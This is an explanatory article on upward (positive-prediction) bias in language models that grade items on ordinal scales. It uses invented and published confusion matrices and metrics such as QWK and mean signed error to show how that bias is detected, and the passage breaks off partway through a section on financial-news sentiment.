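# Positive-prediction bias in language models used as ordinal raters, and whether few-shot examples correct it

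## Language models as raters, and the ways a rater can err

Companies and researchers now often use large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, as graders. They give a model a customer review, a student essay or a search result and ask it to choose a grade from a fixed list, such as negative, neutral or positive. A person or model that does this job is called a rater. Raters make mistakes, some of which run mostly in one direction.

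A review of a programming interface (software that other developers build on) contains the sentence "I know many developers would like to have this". Human annotators marked the sentence neutral, but most of the models in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering* (2026) labelled it positive. It reports demand without judging quality, but the models labelled it positive because it contains an emotion-related word, presumably "like".

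A model's rating errors suggest bias when most of them fall in the same direction. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) gave six language models 1,274 Turkish shop reviews, 288 of which human annotators had labelled neutral. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, labelled 70.1% of the neutral reviews positive and 16.0% neutral, which leaves about 14% labelled negative. If the model had only found neutral reviews hard, its errors would probably have been split more evenly between positive and negative.

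Positive-prediction bias is a systematic tendency to assign higher or more favourable classes than the reference labels. A reference label is the grade, usually given by people, against which the model's grade is compared. The 70.1% figure comes from one small model and one dataset. Karakaş and Şimşek removed common function words from the reviews before testing, so some mixed reviews may have lost the "but" that marked the change in opinion.

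### What makes a scale ordinal

Negative, neutral and positive form an ordinal scale, which means the classes have a fixed order but no fixed distances between them. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) give the example of the scale academics use to review papers, from strong reject to strong accept. Accept is better than weak accept, but we can't tell whether the gap between them equals the gap between weak accept and undecided.

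The order of the grades is enough to make some errors worse than others. Calling a positive review negative is worse than calling it neutral, because neutral lies between the two. Any numbers assigned in that order, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 50, place negative further from positive than neutral is. Common measures such as mean absolute error, the average number of steps between the given grade and the right one, also treat a two-step error as exactly twice as bad as a one-step error, which the order alone does not justify.

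Amigó and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two classes by how many items fall between them. In one of their two illustrations, reviewers rarely give ratings outside the middle of the scale, so weak accept and weak reject are nearly the most extreme ratings in practice, and the pair gets a closeness of 0.23. In the other, most reviewers take a clear stance, so few papers fall between weak accept and weak reject, and the pair gets a closeness of 4.38.

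Grading also differs from ranking. Suppose three items deserve high, low and very low, and a rater gives them very high, high and low. The ranking is correct, but every grade is too high. A measure of rank order alone would not detect the positive-prediction bias here.

### Three things called "positive"

The word "positive" covers at least three different judgements, and it is easy to slide between them.

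In sentiment analysis, "positive" describes the attitude a text expresses. A scathing review is negative even if it is well written or the rater likes the product.

On a quality scale, a favourable rating is a judgement of the item itself. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 ("Unsatisfactory") to 5 ("Outstanding"). The model had no text whose tone it could misread, so a high rating reflects whatever it has learned about the person and about how people usually write appraisals.

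In a binary verdict, "positive" means "yes". *RBCorr* (2026) deals with response bias, where a model favours one answer over the other whatever the question. The wording of the question determines whether "yes" is the lenient answer. A model that leans toward "yes" will be lenient when asked "Is this answer correct?" and harsh when asked "Does this answer contain an error?"

Evidence of one of these errors is not necessarily evidence of another. A model that leans toward "yes" may not give too many fives, and a model that inflates performance ratings may not misread a neutral review. All three errors might have the same cause, but someone has to demonstrate that.

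### From prompt to grade

A grade begins with a prompt, the text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and perhaps a rubric, but no scored examples:

```
Decide whether this product review is negative,
neutral or positive. Reply with one word.

Review: The product arrived on time.
Label:
```

The review here is a stock illustration from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey that offers it as a plain factual statement which a model might wrongly call positive. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of scored examples, known as demonstrations:

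```
Decide whether this product review is negative,
neutral or positive. Reply with one word.

Review: The zip broke within a week.
Label: negative

Review: It comes in three sizes and takes two batteries.
Label: neutral

Review: Comfortable, and I would buy it again.
Label: positive

Review: The product arrived on time.
Label:
```

Demonstrations are extra text for the model to condition on and don't change it permanently, but they can convey where the boundaries lie in a way that the word "neutral" alone does not. A prompt in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025) includes, as its neutral demonstration, a remark that the petrol station across the street is cheaper. Many readers would call that a mild complaint, but the demonstration indicates that this dataset treats it as neutral.

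(The label "five-shot" is ambiguous. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LAMPO*, mean five demonstrations for each class, so fifteen on a three-class scale. Others mean five in total.)

Given the prompt, the model computes a score for every token that could come next, a token being a word or piece of a word. Only the tokens that begin a permitted label matter here. Call the score of label $y$ $s_y$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

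$$p(y) = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_{y'}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores for "The product arrived on time" are 1.0 for negative, 2.5 for neutral and 2.8 for positive. The probabilities are then about 9%, 39% and 52%. The output is usually the most probable label, here "positive". Some set-ups instead draw a label at random according to the probabilities, so the same review can get different grades on different runs. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the scores depend on that reasoning as well as on the prompt.

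A label's probability is harder to calculate when the label is longer than one token. Cook and Song (2026) point out in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that "very positive" and "very negative" start with the same token in the tokeniser of Google's Gemma 4 models. The probability of "very positive" is the probability of "very" multiplied by the probability of "positive" given "very". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that this multiplication favours short labels. On a five-class scale where only the two end classes have two-word names, that could push grades toward the middle for reasons unrelated to the items.

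*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that when models scored political texts from 1 to 9, their answers bunched on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Averaging the nine numbers, each weighted by its probability, produced better measurements than taking the most likely one, but an average treats the steps of the scale as equal.

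Recording only the top label discards information. In the worked example, the top two labels were close, at 52% and 39%, but the recorded label is simply "positive". Many commercial models don't expose their token probabilities, so Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to write down a probability for each category. These written probabilities are also generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

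Part of the 52% may have nothing to do with the review. A model can favour a label regardless of the item, a tendency called its label prior. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a sentiment task with the labels "good" and "atrocious", where the model will favour "good" because that word is far more common in its training text. To estimate the prior, researchers replace the item with a blank or "N/A" and record the probability of each label. Suppose the blank yields 20% negative, 25% neutral and 55% positive. Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching figure gives roughly 0.4, 1.6 and 0.95, so neutral now scores highest. A modest prior is enough to decide the label of a borderline item, though it would hardly affect the rating of a furious review.

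The probe is least trustworthy on scales with a neutral class, where it would be most useful here. Qin and colleagues object that "neutral" is a sensible answer to "N/A" on such a scale, so a high neutral probability may not be a bias. Results on a standard set of film-review sentences with five sentiment classes are consistent with this objection. With five demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 of 42.3 (a 0–100 accuracy score, averaged over the classes) from its raw probabilities, and 38.2 after Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer another explanation, that the demonstrations already covered every class and left little to correct. Demonstrations can themselves shift the label prior, for instance toward whichever label appears last.

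### Four patterns of error

Psychologists were cataloguing the errors of human raters a century ago, and their terms also apply well to language models. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, defines leniency as scores that are consistently too high compared with other raters or with benchmark ratings, and severity as the reverse. When scores are compared with reference labels, leniency is positive-prediction bias and severity is downward bias. Central tendency means rating too close to the midpoint, so that low items are scored too high and high items too low. Random error shifts scores in no consistent direction.

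Here are five items, with reference labels from 1 to 5 and four imaginary raters:

| Item | Reference label | Upward shift | Downward shift | Central tendency | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Every rater gets one item right and misses the other four by one step, so all of them have 20% accuracy and the same average error. They differ only in the direction of their misses for each class. A confusion matrix shows this direction because it counts how often each reference class received each predicted class.

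The upward rater and the central-tendency rater give items A and B identical grades. A study that checks only poor items, or whose items are mostly poor, therefore cannot distinguish a model that inflates every grade from one that avoids the ends of the scale, so it has to check good items too. Because no grade can go below 1 or above 5, even random errors on items that belong at the extremes move toward the middle of the scale.

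Real models show more than one of these patterns. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) reports a downward shift on French product reviews, where GPT-5.4 called 21 of 250 positive reviews negative and only 2 of 250 negative reviews positive. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that models overused "neutral" on Bengali social media posts that did express a sentiment. This is a pull toward the middle, the opposite of what Llama 3.1 8B did with neutral Turkish reviews. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews several earlier studies of models as evaluators that also found scores compressed toward the centre.

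A high average is not enough to establish leniency. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found that the most popular test in the research they reviewed compared the mean rating with the midpoint of the scale. That test assumes the average item is middling, which may not be true of employees at a firm that hires well. The same problem arises with Rilke and Sliwka's chief executives, since perhaps most of them did meet expectations. Their second prompt avoids it by telling GPT-5-mini to give a 1 to the worst fifth of the group, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on. Each class should therefore contain 20% of the executives, but the model put 0.2% in the lowest and 3.4% in the one above, so its ratings are too high regardless of which executives performed worst.

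Correlation with human scores can also hide a shift in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models, including several versions of Claude up to Opus 4.6, graded 977 Portuguese exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores ranged only from .47 to .56, but their severity differed by as much as 219 points.

### The people behind the reference labels

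The reference label, treated so far as the truth, is itself a rating, usually by a person, and people are lenient and inconsistent too. In published appraisal data that Rilke and Sliwka collected from firms using five-point scales, managers rarely used the lowest two grades and gave most employees the middle grade or the one above it. Measured against labels like these, an accurate model would appear to have a downward bias.

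People also disagree most about the distinction between neutral and positive, where models make the error that opened this section. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) examines a financial sentiment dataset whose annotators agreed 98.7% of the time when separating positive from negative, but only 75.2% when separating positive from neutral. Some of a model's neutral-to-positive "errors" on such data will be on items that a reasonable annotator would also have called positive. This can explain a fair number of misses, but it is a poor explanation for 70%.

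The source of the reference labels can affect how accurate a rater appears. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) found that app users who give three stars frequently write in plainly positive or negative terms, although researchers often treat three stars as "neutral". The study's sentiment classifier, a smaller model than the ones discussed above, scored an F1 of 0.138 (out of 1) on the neutral class against star-based labels and 0.539 against labels from two people who read the text.

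Sunkavalli's essays had a similar weakness. Each had only one set of scores, taken from online correction platforms, with no record of who gave them. Sunkavalli therefore used the human scores only to set the zero point of the severity scale. Measuring each model against the average of all twelve instead did not change the 219-point spread. This makes it well established that the models disagree with one another, but the claim that any one of them is too generous is only as reliable as the human scores.

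## What a confusion matrix shows about rating errors

Suppose that a model rates 300 reviews and that, for the moment, we take the reference labels as correct. Here is an invented confusion matrix for it, with reference classes in the rows and predicted classes in the columns:

| Reference label | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral | Predicted positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 60 | 15 | 25 | 100 |
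| Neutral | 5 | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Positive | 1 | 4 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 66 | 54 | 180 | 300 |

The correct ratings lie on the diagonal (60, 35 and 95) and add up to 190, so accuracy is 63.3%. The model rated 100 reviews too high (the cells to the right of the diagonal) and 10 too low (the cells to the left), which accuracy alone doesn't show.

Some papers, such as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), put the predictions in the rows rather than the columns. A reader who missed this would mistake an upward bias for a downward one.

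### Rows, columns and totals

Write $n_{ij}$ for the count in row $i$ and column $j$, $r_i$ for the total of row $i$, and $c_j$ for the total of column $j$. Three measures come straight from the table:

$$\text{recall}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{r_i} \qquad \text{precision}_j = \frac{n_{jj}}{c_j} \qquad \text{over-prediction ratio}_j = \frac{c_j}{r_j}$$

Row recall is the share of a reference class that the model rated correctly: 60% for negative, 35% for neutral and 95% for positive. Neutral recall is low, but only the rest of the row shows the direction of the errors, with 5% of neutral reviews rated too low and 60% too high.

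Column precision is the share of predictions for a class that are correct. It is 52.8% for positive, so nearly half of this model's "positive" ratings are wrong. The model seldom rates a review negative, but 90.9% of its negative ratings are correct.

The over-prediction ratio is the number of times the model predicted a class divided by the number of items in that class. *Balancing Class Accuracies for Language Models in Inference Time* (Lin and You, 2024) defines over-prediction as more predictions of a class than there are items in it, which is a ratio above 1. Here the ratio is 1.8 for positive, 0.54 for neutral and 0.66 for negative. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the ratings are right, because items wrongly placed in a class can offset items wrongly left out of it.

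The ratio also equals recall divided by precision, because the number of correct ratings cancels, so readers can calculate it when a paper reports precision and recall but no matrix. *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* (Yoon, Bulovic and Miller, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, could judge if research abstracts supported claims from clinical trials. Recall for "true" was 0.976 and precision was 0.338, so the model answered "true" about 2.9 times as often as it should have. When the same model judged whether sentences were grammatical, recall for "acceptable" was 0.547 and precision was 0.868. The ratio was 0.63, which means the model answered "acceptable" too rarely.

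### Summaries in a single number

Most papers compress the matrix further. Code the classes as −1, 0 and 1, and write $y$ for an item's reference label, $\hat{y}$ for its predicted label and $N$ for the number of items. Then:

$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum (\hat{y} - y) \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |\hat{y} - y|$$

The invented model has a mean signed error of +0.38 and a mean absolute error of 0.45. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) measures bias by mean signed error, where positive values indicate leniency and negative values indicate harshness. Both measures assume that the steps between adjacent ratings are equal.

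Macro-F1 gives each class a score that combines its recall and precision, then averages the scores over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \frac{2\,n_{ii}}{r_i + c_i}$$

Macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores, is 0.62 for this matrix. It ignores the order of the classes, so it penalizes calling a negative review positive no more than calling it neutral. Opitz also warns that some papers use the same name for a different formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines them. That formula gives 0.66 on the same matrix, and the two can differ by as much as 0.5.

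Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard measure in essay scoring. It does use the order of the classes, and it penalises an error by the square of its distance. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) defines it as:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, n_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}} \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2} \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{r_i\, c_j}{N}$$

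The term $e_{ij}$ is the count we would expect if the model had assigned classes without regard to the items, but used each class as often as it did. With three classes, a one-step error has weight 1/4 and a two-step error has weight 1. The weighted errors add up to 47 observed and 111.5 expected, so QWK is 1 − 47/111.5, or 0.58. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

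A second model with the same errors reversed would label negative reviews 95/4/1 (negative, neutral, positive), neutral ones 60/35/5 and positive ones 25/15/60. Its ratings would be too low on average, whereas the first model's were too high, but the two would have identical accuracy, mean absolute error, macro-F1 and QWK. The mean signed error would change to −0.38, and the over-prediction ratio for positive to 0.66. Identifying the direction of a bias therefore requires one of these two numbers or the matrix itself.

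QWK falls when a model is too lenient or too harsh, because the offset adds to the observed errors. But as Sunkavalli points out, we can't tell from a QWK of 0.30 whether a grader scores 30 points above the human scale or 190 below it.

Quadratic weighted kappa also depends on choices unrelated to the grader. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, cite 0.70 as the usual threshold for accepting an automated essay scorer. On one set of essays, their simplest scoring model, a ridge regression, reached 0.66 when the reference label was the average of two human scores and 0.74 when it was the sum of the same scores. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, report that the metric can also mislead when the dataset is small or the classes are unbalanced.

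The plain agreement rate can also mislead. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) stresses that some agreement happens by chance. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) found that models agreeing with people on over 90% of answers could still be more than 10 points off in the overall score.

### The same model on a different corpus

Suppose the invented model now rates 1,000 reviews of a popular product, of which 100 are negative, 100 neutral and 800 positive. Its rating pattern within each class is the same as before, so it still rates 60% of neutral reviews as positive. Opitz calls this kind of rescaling prevalence scaling, where prevalence is the share of items that belong to a class.

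Accuracy rises to 85.5%. The model labels 845 reviews (84.5%) positive, and the true share is 80%, so the bias nearly disappears from the totals. However, the model still labels 85 of the 200 negative and neutral reviews positive, and these errors are hard to notice beside 760 correct positives.

| Measure | Balanced corpus | Mostly positive corpus | Balanced corpus, errors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
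| Accuracy | 63.3% | 85.5% | 63.3% |
| Average row recall | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Over-prediction ratio, positive | 1.80 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| Mean signed error | +0.38 | +0.07 | −0.38 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| QWK | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Only the average row recall is the same in the first two columns. QWK improves even though the model hasn't, which fits the warning in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) that QWK can change with class balance alone.

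On a corpus of 800 negative reviews and 100 of each other kind, the same model would predict "positive" 355 times, although only 100 reviews are positive. Compared with the balanced case, the over-prediction ratio would nearly double to 3.55, but accuracy would barely change, at 61.0%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a formula for this effect. If a share $x$ of the items is truly positive, the share that the model labels positive is:

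$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

TPR is the share of positive items that the model labels positive, and FPR is the share of all other items that it labels positive. For the invented model, these are 95% and 42.5% if negative and neutral reviews are equally common. At these rates, the predicted share of positives equals the true share when 89.5% of reviews are positive. Above that point, the model predicts too few positives despite its strong upward bias.

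*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same reversal for a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The judge overstates the accuracy of weak systems and understates that of strong ones. According to the formula, the crossover is at a true accuracy of 75%.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by their average row recall because it doesn't depend on class balance. This is good advice for their purpose, comparing several systems, but a judge chosen this way can still over-predict. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. The judge with the better average recall flagged 196 responses and the other flagged 116, so the recommended judge overcounted more.

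A better way to detect bias is to calculate the error for each row and then average the rows. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019), a competition to rate tweets on a five-point scale, did this with absolute error because its classes were unbalanced. The same method works for signed error. The invented model's row errors are +0.65, +0.55 and −0.06, which average +0.38 whatever the mix of reviews.

### Shift, central tendency and collapse

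The main patterns of error look different in a matrix. Each cell below gives invented percentages in the order negative / neutral / positive:

| Reference label | Upward shift | Central tendency | Class collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 50 / 45 / 5 | 50 / 48 / 2 | 85 / 5 / 10 |
| Neutral | 3 / 47 / 50 | 10 / 80 / 10 | 5 / 10 / 85 |
| Positive | 0 / 3 / 97 | 2 / 48 / 50 | 2 / 8 / 90 |

In an upward shift, the errors lie to the right of the diagonal in every row except the last, which has no cells there. In central tendency, both outer rows have errors in the middle column, and these cancel, so the average signed error is zero. In class collapse, two or more rows look nearly the same, as the neutral and positive rows do here.

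Shift and collapse are hard to tell apart on a three-point scale. If a model rates every item one step too high, neutral items become positive and positive items stay positive, so the top two classes merge. The difference is easier to see on a five-point scale, because a shift would also turn 1s into 2s and 2s into 3s.

Moving the grades back down can partly correct a shift. After a full collapse, however, the grades no longer distinguish neutral reviews from positive ones, so the confusion matrix can't be inverted to estimate how many reviews truly belong to each class.

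Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, published a real matrix that shows central tendency. The model was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that Gayed had trained further on 480 scored essays. It then scored 12,100 English essays from the TOEFL, a language test for non-native speakers:

| Reference band | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high | Total |
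|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 | 562 | 2 | 1,330 |
| Medium | 268 | 5,579 | 721 | 6,568 |
| High | 0 | 1,134 | 3,068 | 4,202 |

The model raised 42.3% of low essays to medium and lowered 27.0% of high essays to medium. The usual summaries give little hint of this. QWK was 0.702, just over the usual threshold, and the mean signed error works out at −0.01. The model was within one band of the reference label on 99.98% of essays, but on a three-band scale that is a very easy test: a rater who answered "medium" every time would score 100%. (Agreement within one point also hid errors when models graded clock drawings, a common test for cognitive decline.)

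Lin and You report a clear case of collapse in Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. After seeing one example, the model sorted news stories into four topics and labelled 822 of 1,240 technology stories "business". It used that label 2,129 times in total, although only 1,204 stories were about business. News topics have no order, so this collapse is neither upward nor downward. On a rating scale, the same failure would appear as a bias if the overused class lay near one end.

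### Errors at the ends of the scale

A model that rates many negative reviews too high isn't necessarily biased upward, because every error on a negative review is an upward error.

A model that picks one of the three labels at random has no preference for high grades, but it rates two thirds of negative reviews too high and two thirds of positive reviews too low. On a corpus that is 80% negative, 10% neutral and 10% positive, its mean signed error is +0.7. If the negative and positive shares are swapped, the error is −0.7. So even the mean signed error, which does show direction, can indicate a large bias that comes entirely from the choice of items. Averaging the error within each row and then across rows fixes this case, because the random model's row means are +1, 0 and −1, which average to zero.

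Two checks help distinguish positive bias from random error. The first is to compare the ends of the scale, which random errors would affect about equally. The invented model rates 40% of negative reviews too high but only 5% of positive reviews too low. The second is to look at the middle rows, where errors can go either way. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, called most of the neutral Turkish reviews positive, and the invented model rates 60 neutral reviews too high and only 5 too low.

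Gayed's matrix is less clear-cut. The model moved 11.0% of medium essays up and 4.1% down, and averaging its signed error by row gives +0.07 instead of −0.01. These figures suggest a slight upward lean on top of the central tendency, but the corpus has three times as many high essays as low ones, so there are probably more medium essays near the upper boundary than near the lower one. A model with no lean might therefore produce the same medium row.

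### Limits of the matrix

Recall is less certain for rows with few items. Gayed's corpus contains only 15 low-scoring essays by native German speakers, and the model rated 3 of them correctly. Recall is therefore 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 45%, and changing the rating of one essay could shift it by almost 7 percentage points. Poor items are often the rarest in a dataset, so the row that matters most for positive-prediction bias may also be the least certain.

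The row rates also depend on which items are in each class. Rescaling a matrix to a new corpus assumes that the new neutral reviews resemble the old ones. In Gayed's data, the model raised 51.1% of low essays by speakers of European languages to medium, but only 34.0% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The first group's essays may have been better within the low band, or the model may have responded to stylistic features that the rubric doesn't reward. Either way, a different mix of writers would have changed the row rates.

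Errors in the reference labels can look like central tendency in the model's ratings, because of regression to the mean. Some essays have very low human scores because the rater was too harsh that day. Even a perfect grader would score those essays higher, and would likewise score some of the top essays lower.

Sunkavalli encountered this problem with the Portuguese exam essays. On a scale of 1,000, the models scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. To find out how much of this compression was real, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that each had two trained human raters, grouped the essays by the first rater's score and compared the models' scores with the second rater's. The second rater's mistakes are independent of the grouping, so they can't create the compression. It remained in two sets, was absent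 in a third and reversed in the fourth. The Portuguese figures are therefore best read as upper limits on the compression.

Label errors can also affect single cells of the matrix. Gayed's model was off by two bands on only two essays, both of which were labelled low but scored high by the model. Both texts break off mid-sentence, and what remains reads as competent writing, so the errors may come from the data rather than the model.

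A confusion matrix doesn't show why a model makes its errors. The hypothetical model might label 60 neutral reviews positive because it tends to output the word "positive" whatever the text, because it treats politeness as praise, or because the annotators had a broader idea of "neutral" than the prompt conveyed. All of these would produce the same row. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time, such as the label words or the instructions, and see whether the row changes.

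## Zero-shot studies that find ratings too high

### Search relevance

Researchers usually evaluate a search engine against relevance grades that people have assigned to passages of text. The grading is slow, so many researchers now give the job to language models. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, compared four small open models with human assessors on test collections from 2019 and 2020. The scale ran from 0 (non-relevant) through 1 (related) and 2 (highly relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each cell below gives the 2019 figure, then the 2020 figure:

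| Model | Overrated | Underrated | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% / 66.5% | 8.4% / 5.4% | +0.74 / +0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% / 55.1% | 10.5% / 7.5% | +0.56 / +0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7% / 51.1% | 12.2% / 8.0% | +0.56 / +0.69 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47.0% / 44.6% | 10.3% / 6.6% | +0.46 / +0.52 |

All four models overrated passages at least four times as often as they underrated them. But both rates are percentages of all passages, so the ratio between them depends on how many passages deserved low grades.

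A second run makes it possible to work this out. In that run the models answered only "relevant" or "non-relevant", and human grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant. Yu and colleagues report the errors in each direction along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E} \qquad E = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Here $A$ is the share of passages on which the model and the human agree, $E$ is the agreement expected by chance, $p$ is the share that humans called relevant and $q$ is the share that the model called relevant. In 2019, Qwen overrated 20.6% of passages and underrated 6.1%, so $A$ is 73.3% and $q$ is 14.5 points above $p$. Its kappa of 0.421 then implies that $E$ is 53.9% and $p$ is about 27%. (The equation has a second solution, but 27% is the only one that all four models share.) The same calculation gives about 15% for 2020. Dividing the errors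 by the size of each class produces the row rates:

| Model | Irrelevant passages called relevant | Relevant passages called irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52% / 52% | 14% / 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% / 26% | 28% / 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26% / 22% | 41% / 42% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 28% / 27% | 23% / 19% |

On the yes-or-no question, only Gemma leans strongly toward "relevant". Qwen leans slightly that way, Mistral is about even, and Llama rejects relevant passages at a higher rate than it accepts irrelevant ones. Llama still overrates more passages than it underrates, because most of the passages were irrelevant.

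The evidence for an upward bias is better on the four-grade scale, though the headline percentages overstate it there too. Suppose 55% of the 2019 passages deserved a 0, 18% a 1, 19% a 2 and 8% a 3. These shares are invented, but they fit the 27% above. A rater who picked grades at random would overrate 55% of the passages and underrate 20%, with a mean signed error of +0.70. The four models overrated about as many passages as this random rater, but underrated only about half as many. An unbiased rater with some skill should make fewer errors than the random rater in both directions.

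Yu and colleagues also examined which human grades turned into which model grades. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but they often gave it a 1 or a 2. (The matrices printed in the paper show something else, namely how Qwen's own grades changed after another model had rewritten the passages. Shortening a passage tended to lower its grade, and padding out a low-graded passage tended to raise it.)

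Many of these errors don't change whether a passage counts as relevant. When Yu and colleagues merged the four grades into two, the models overrated fewer passages than in the yes-or-no run. For Llama in 2019, this puts the merged rate below the yes-or-no rate of 18.8%, compared with 49.7% on the full scale. At least three in five of its full-scale overratings must therefore have raised a 0 to a 1 or a 2 to a 3. The same reasoning gives at least one in three for Gemma in 2020.

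The models assigned high probabilities to their wrong grades. In the 2019 graded run, Gemma gave its chosen label an average probability of 98.9% when it wrongly rated a passage relevant and 98.7% when it did so correctly. The widest gap was Llama's in 2020, at 87.0% for wrong ratings and 90.8% for correct ones. A researcher therefore can't find the overrated passages by looking for low-probability grades. The high probabilities also suggest that most errors weren't near-ties between labels. They don't indicate an upward bias in particular, however, because they were nearly as high when the models wrongly rated a passage irrelevant.

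In another test, the models chose the better of two passages, with each pair shown in both orders. Depending on the model and year, the choice flipped with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. When the choice didn't flip, it was right 85% to 93% of the time. Yu and colleagues treat a flip as a tie and count it as overrating the worse passage. That interpretation seems too strong, since a model that underrated the better passage, or favoured whichever came first, would produce the same flips.

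The clearest cases of irrelevant passages reaching the top grade come from passages that Yu and colleagues altered. They took passages that both the human and the model had graded 0 and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- An answer that avoids the query's words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep growing throughout their lives.
- A sentence that contains the words "goldfish" and "grow" but only presents them as an example of word grouping.
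- The query itself.

The first version answers the query, yet most models gave such passages only a 1 or a 2. The other two add no information, so the correct grade is still 0. The word-grouping sentence raised Gemma's grades about as much as a real answer did, but left most of Qwen's at 0. When only the query was inserted, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. Some models can therefore give the top grade to a passage that doesn't answer the query, but ordinary passages seldom open by repeating the query.

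These results all come from one family of prompts and from models far smaller than today's leading models. The models may also have seen the human grades during training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

### Neutral news about companies

The search study merged grades, so it does not show whether models mainly overrate bad items or borderline ones. Sentiment data with a neutral class helps separate the two. *Reasoning or Overthinking* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini on 4,845 sentences from financial news. Five to eight annotators labelled each sentence, and the majority label served as the reference.

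The most common error was calling a neutral sentence positive. The paper reports rates of 22–26% for o3-mini, depending on the prompt, and about 12–14% for GPT-4o. The matrices show that these are shares of all sentences, although the paper's wording suggests shares of the neutral ones. Neutral sentences make up 59.3% of the data, so o3-mini's 25.3% with the plainest prompt means that it called 43% of neutral sentences positive, and GPT-4o's 11.8% means that it did so for 20%.

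Here are the row rates for four of the set-ups. "Direct" means that the prompt asked for a label without written reasoning, though o3-mini reasons internally in any case:

| Model and prompt | Neutral called positive | Positive called neutral | Neutral called negative | Negative called positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 20% | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 24% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
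| GPT-4.1, short reasoning | 36% | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| o3-mini, direct | 43% | 5% | 9% | 3% |

GPT-4o shows little sign of bias at the boundary between positive and neutral. It labeled 20% of neutral sentences positive and 19% of positive sentences neutral, and an unclear boundary should cause errors in both directions. The annotators agreed on positive versus neutral only 75.2% of the time, so GPT-4o's error rate is in the same range as their disagreement.

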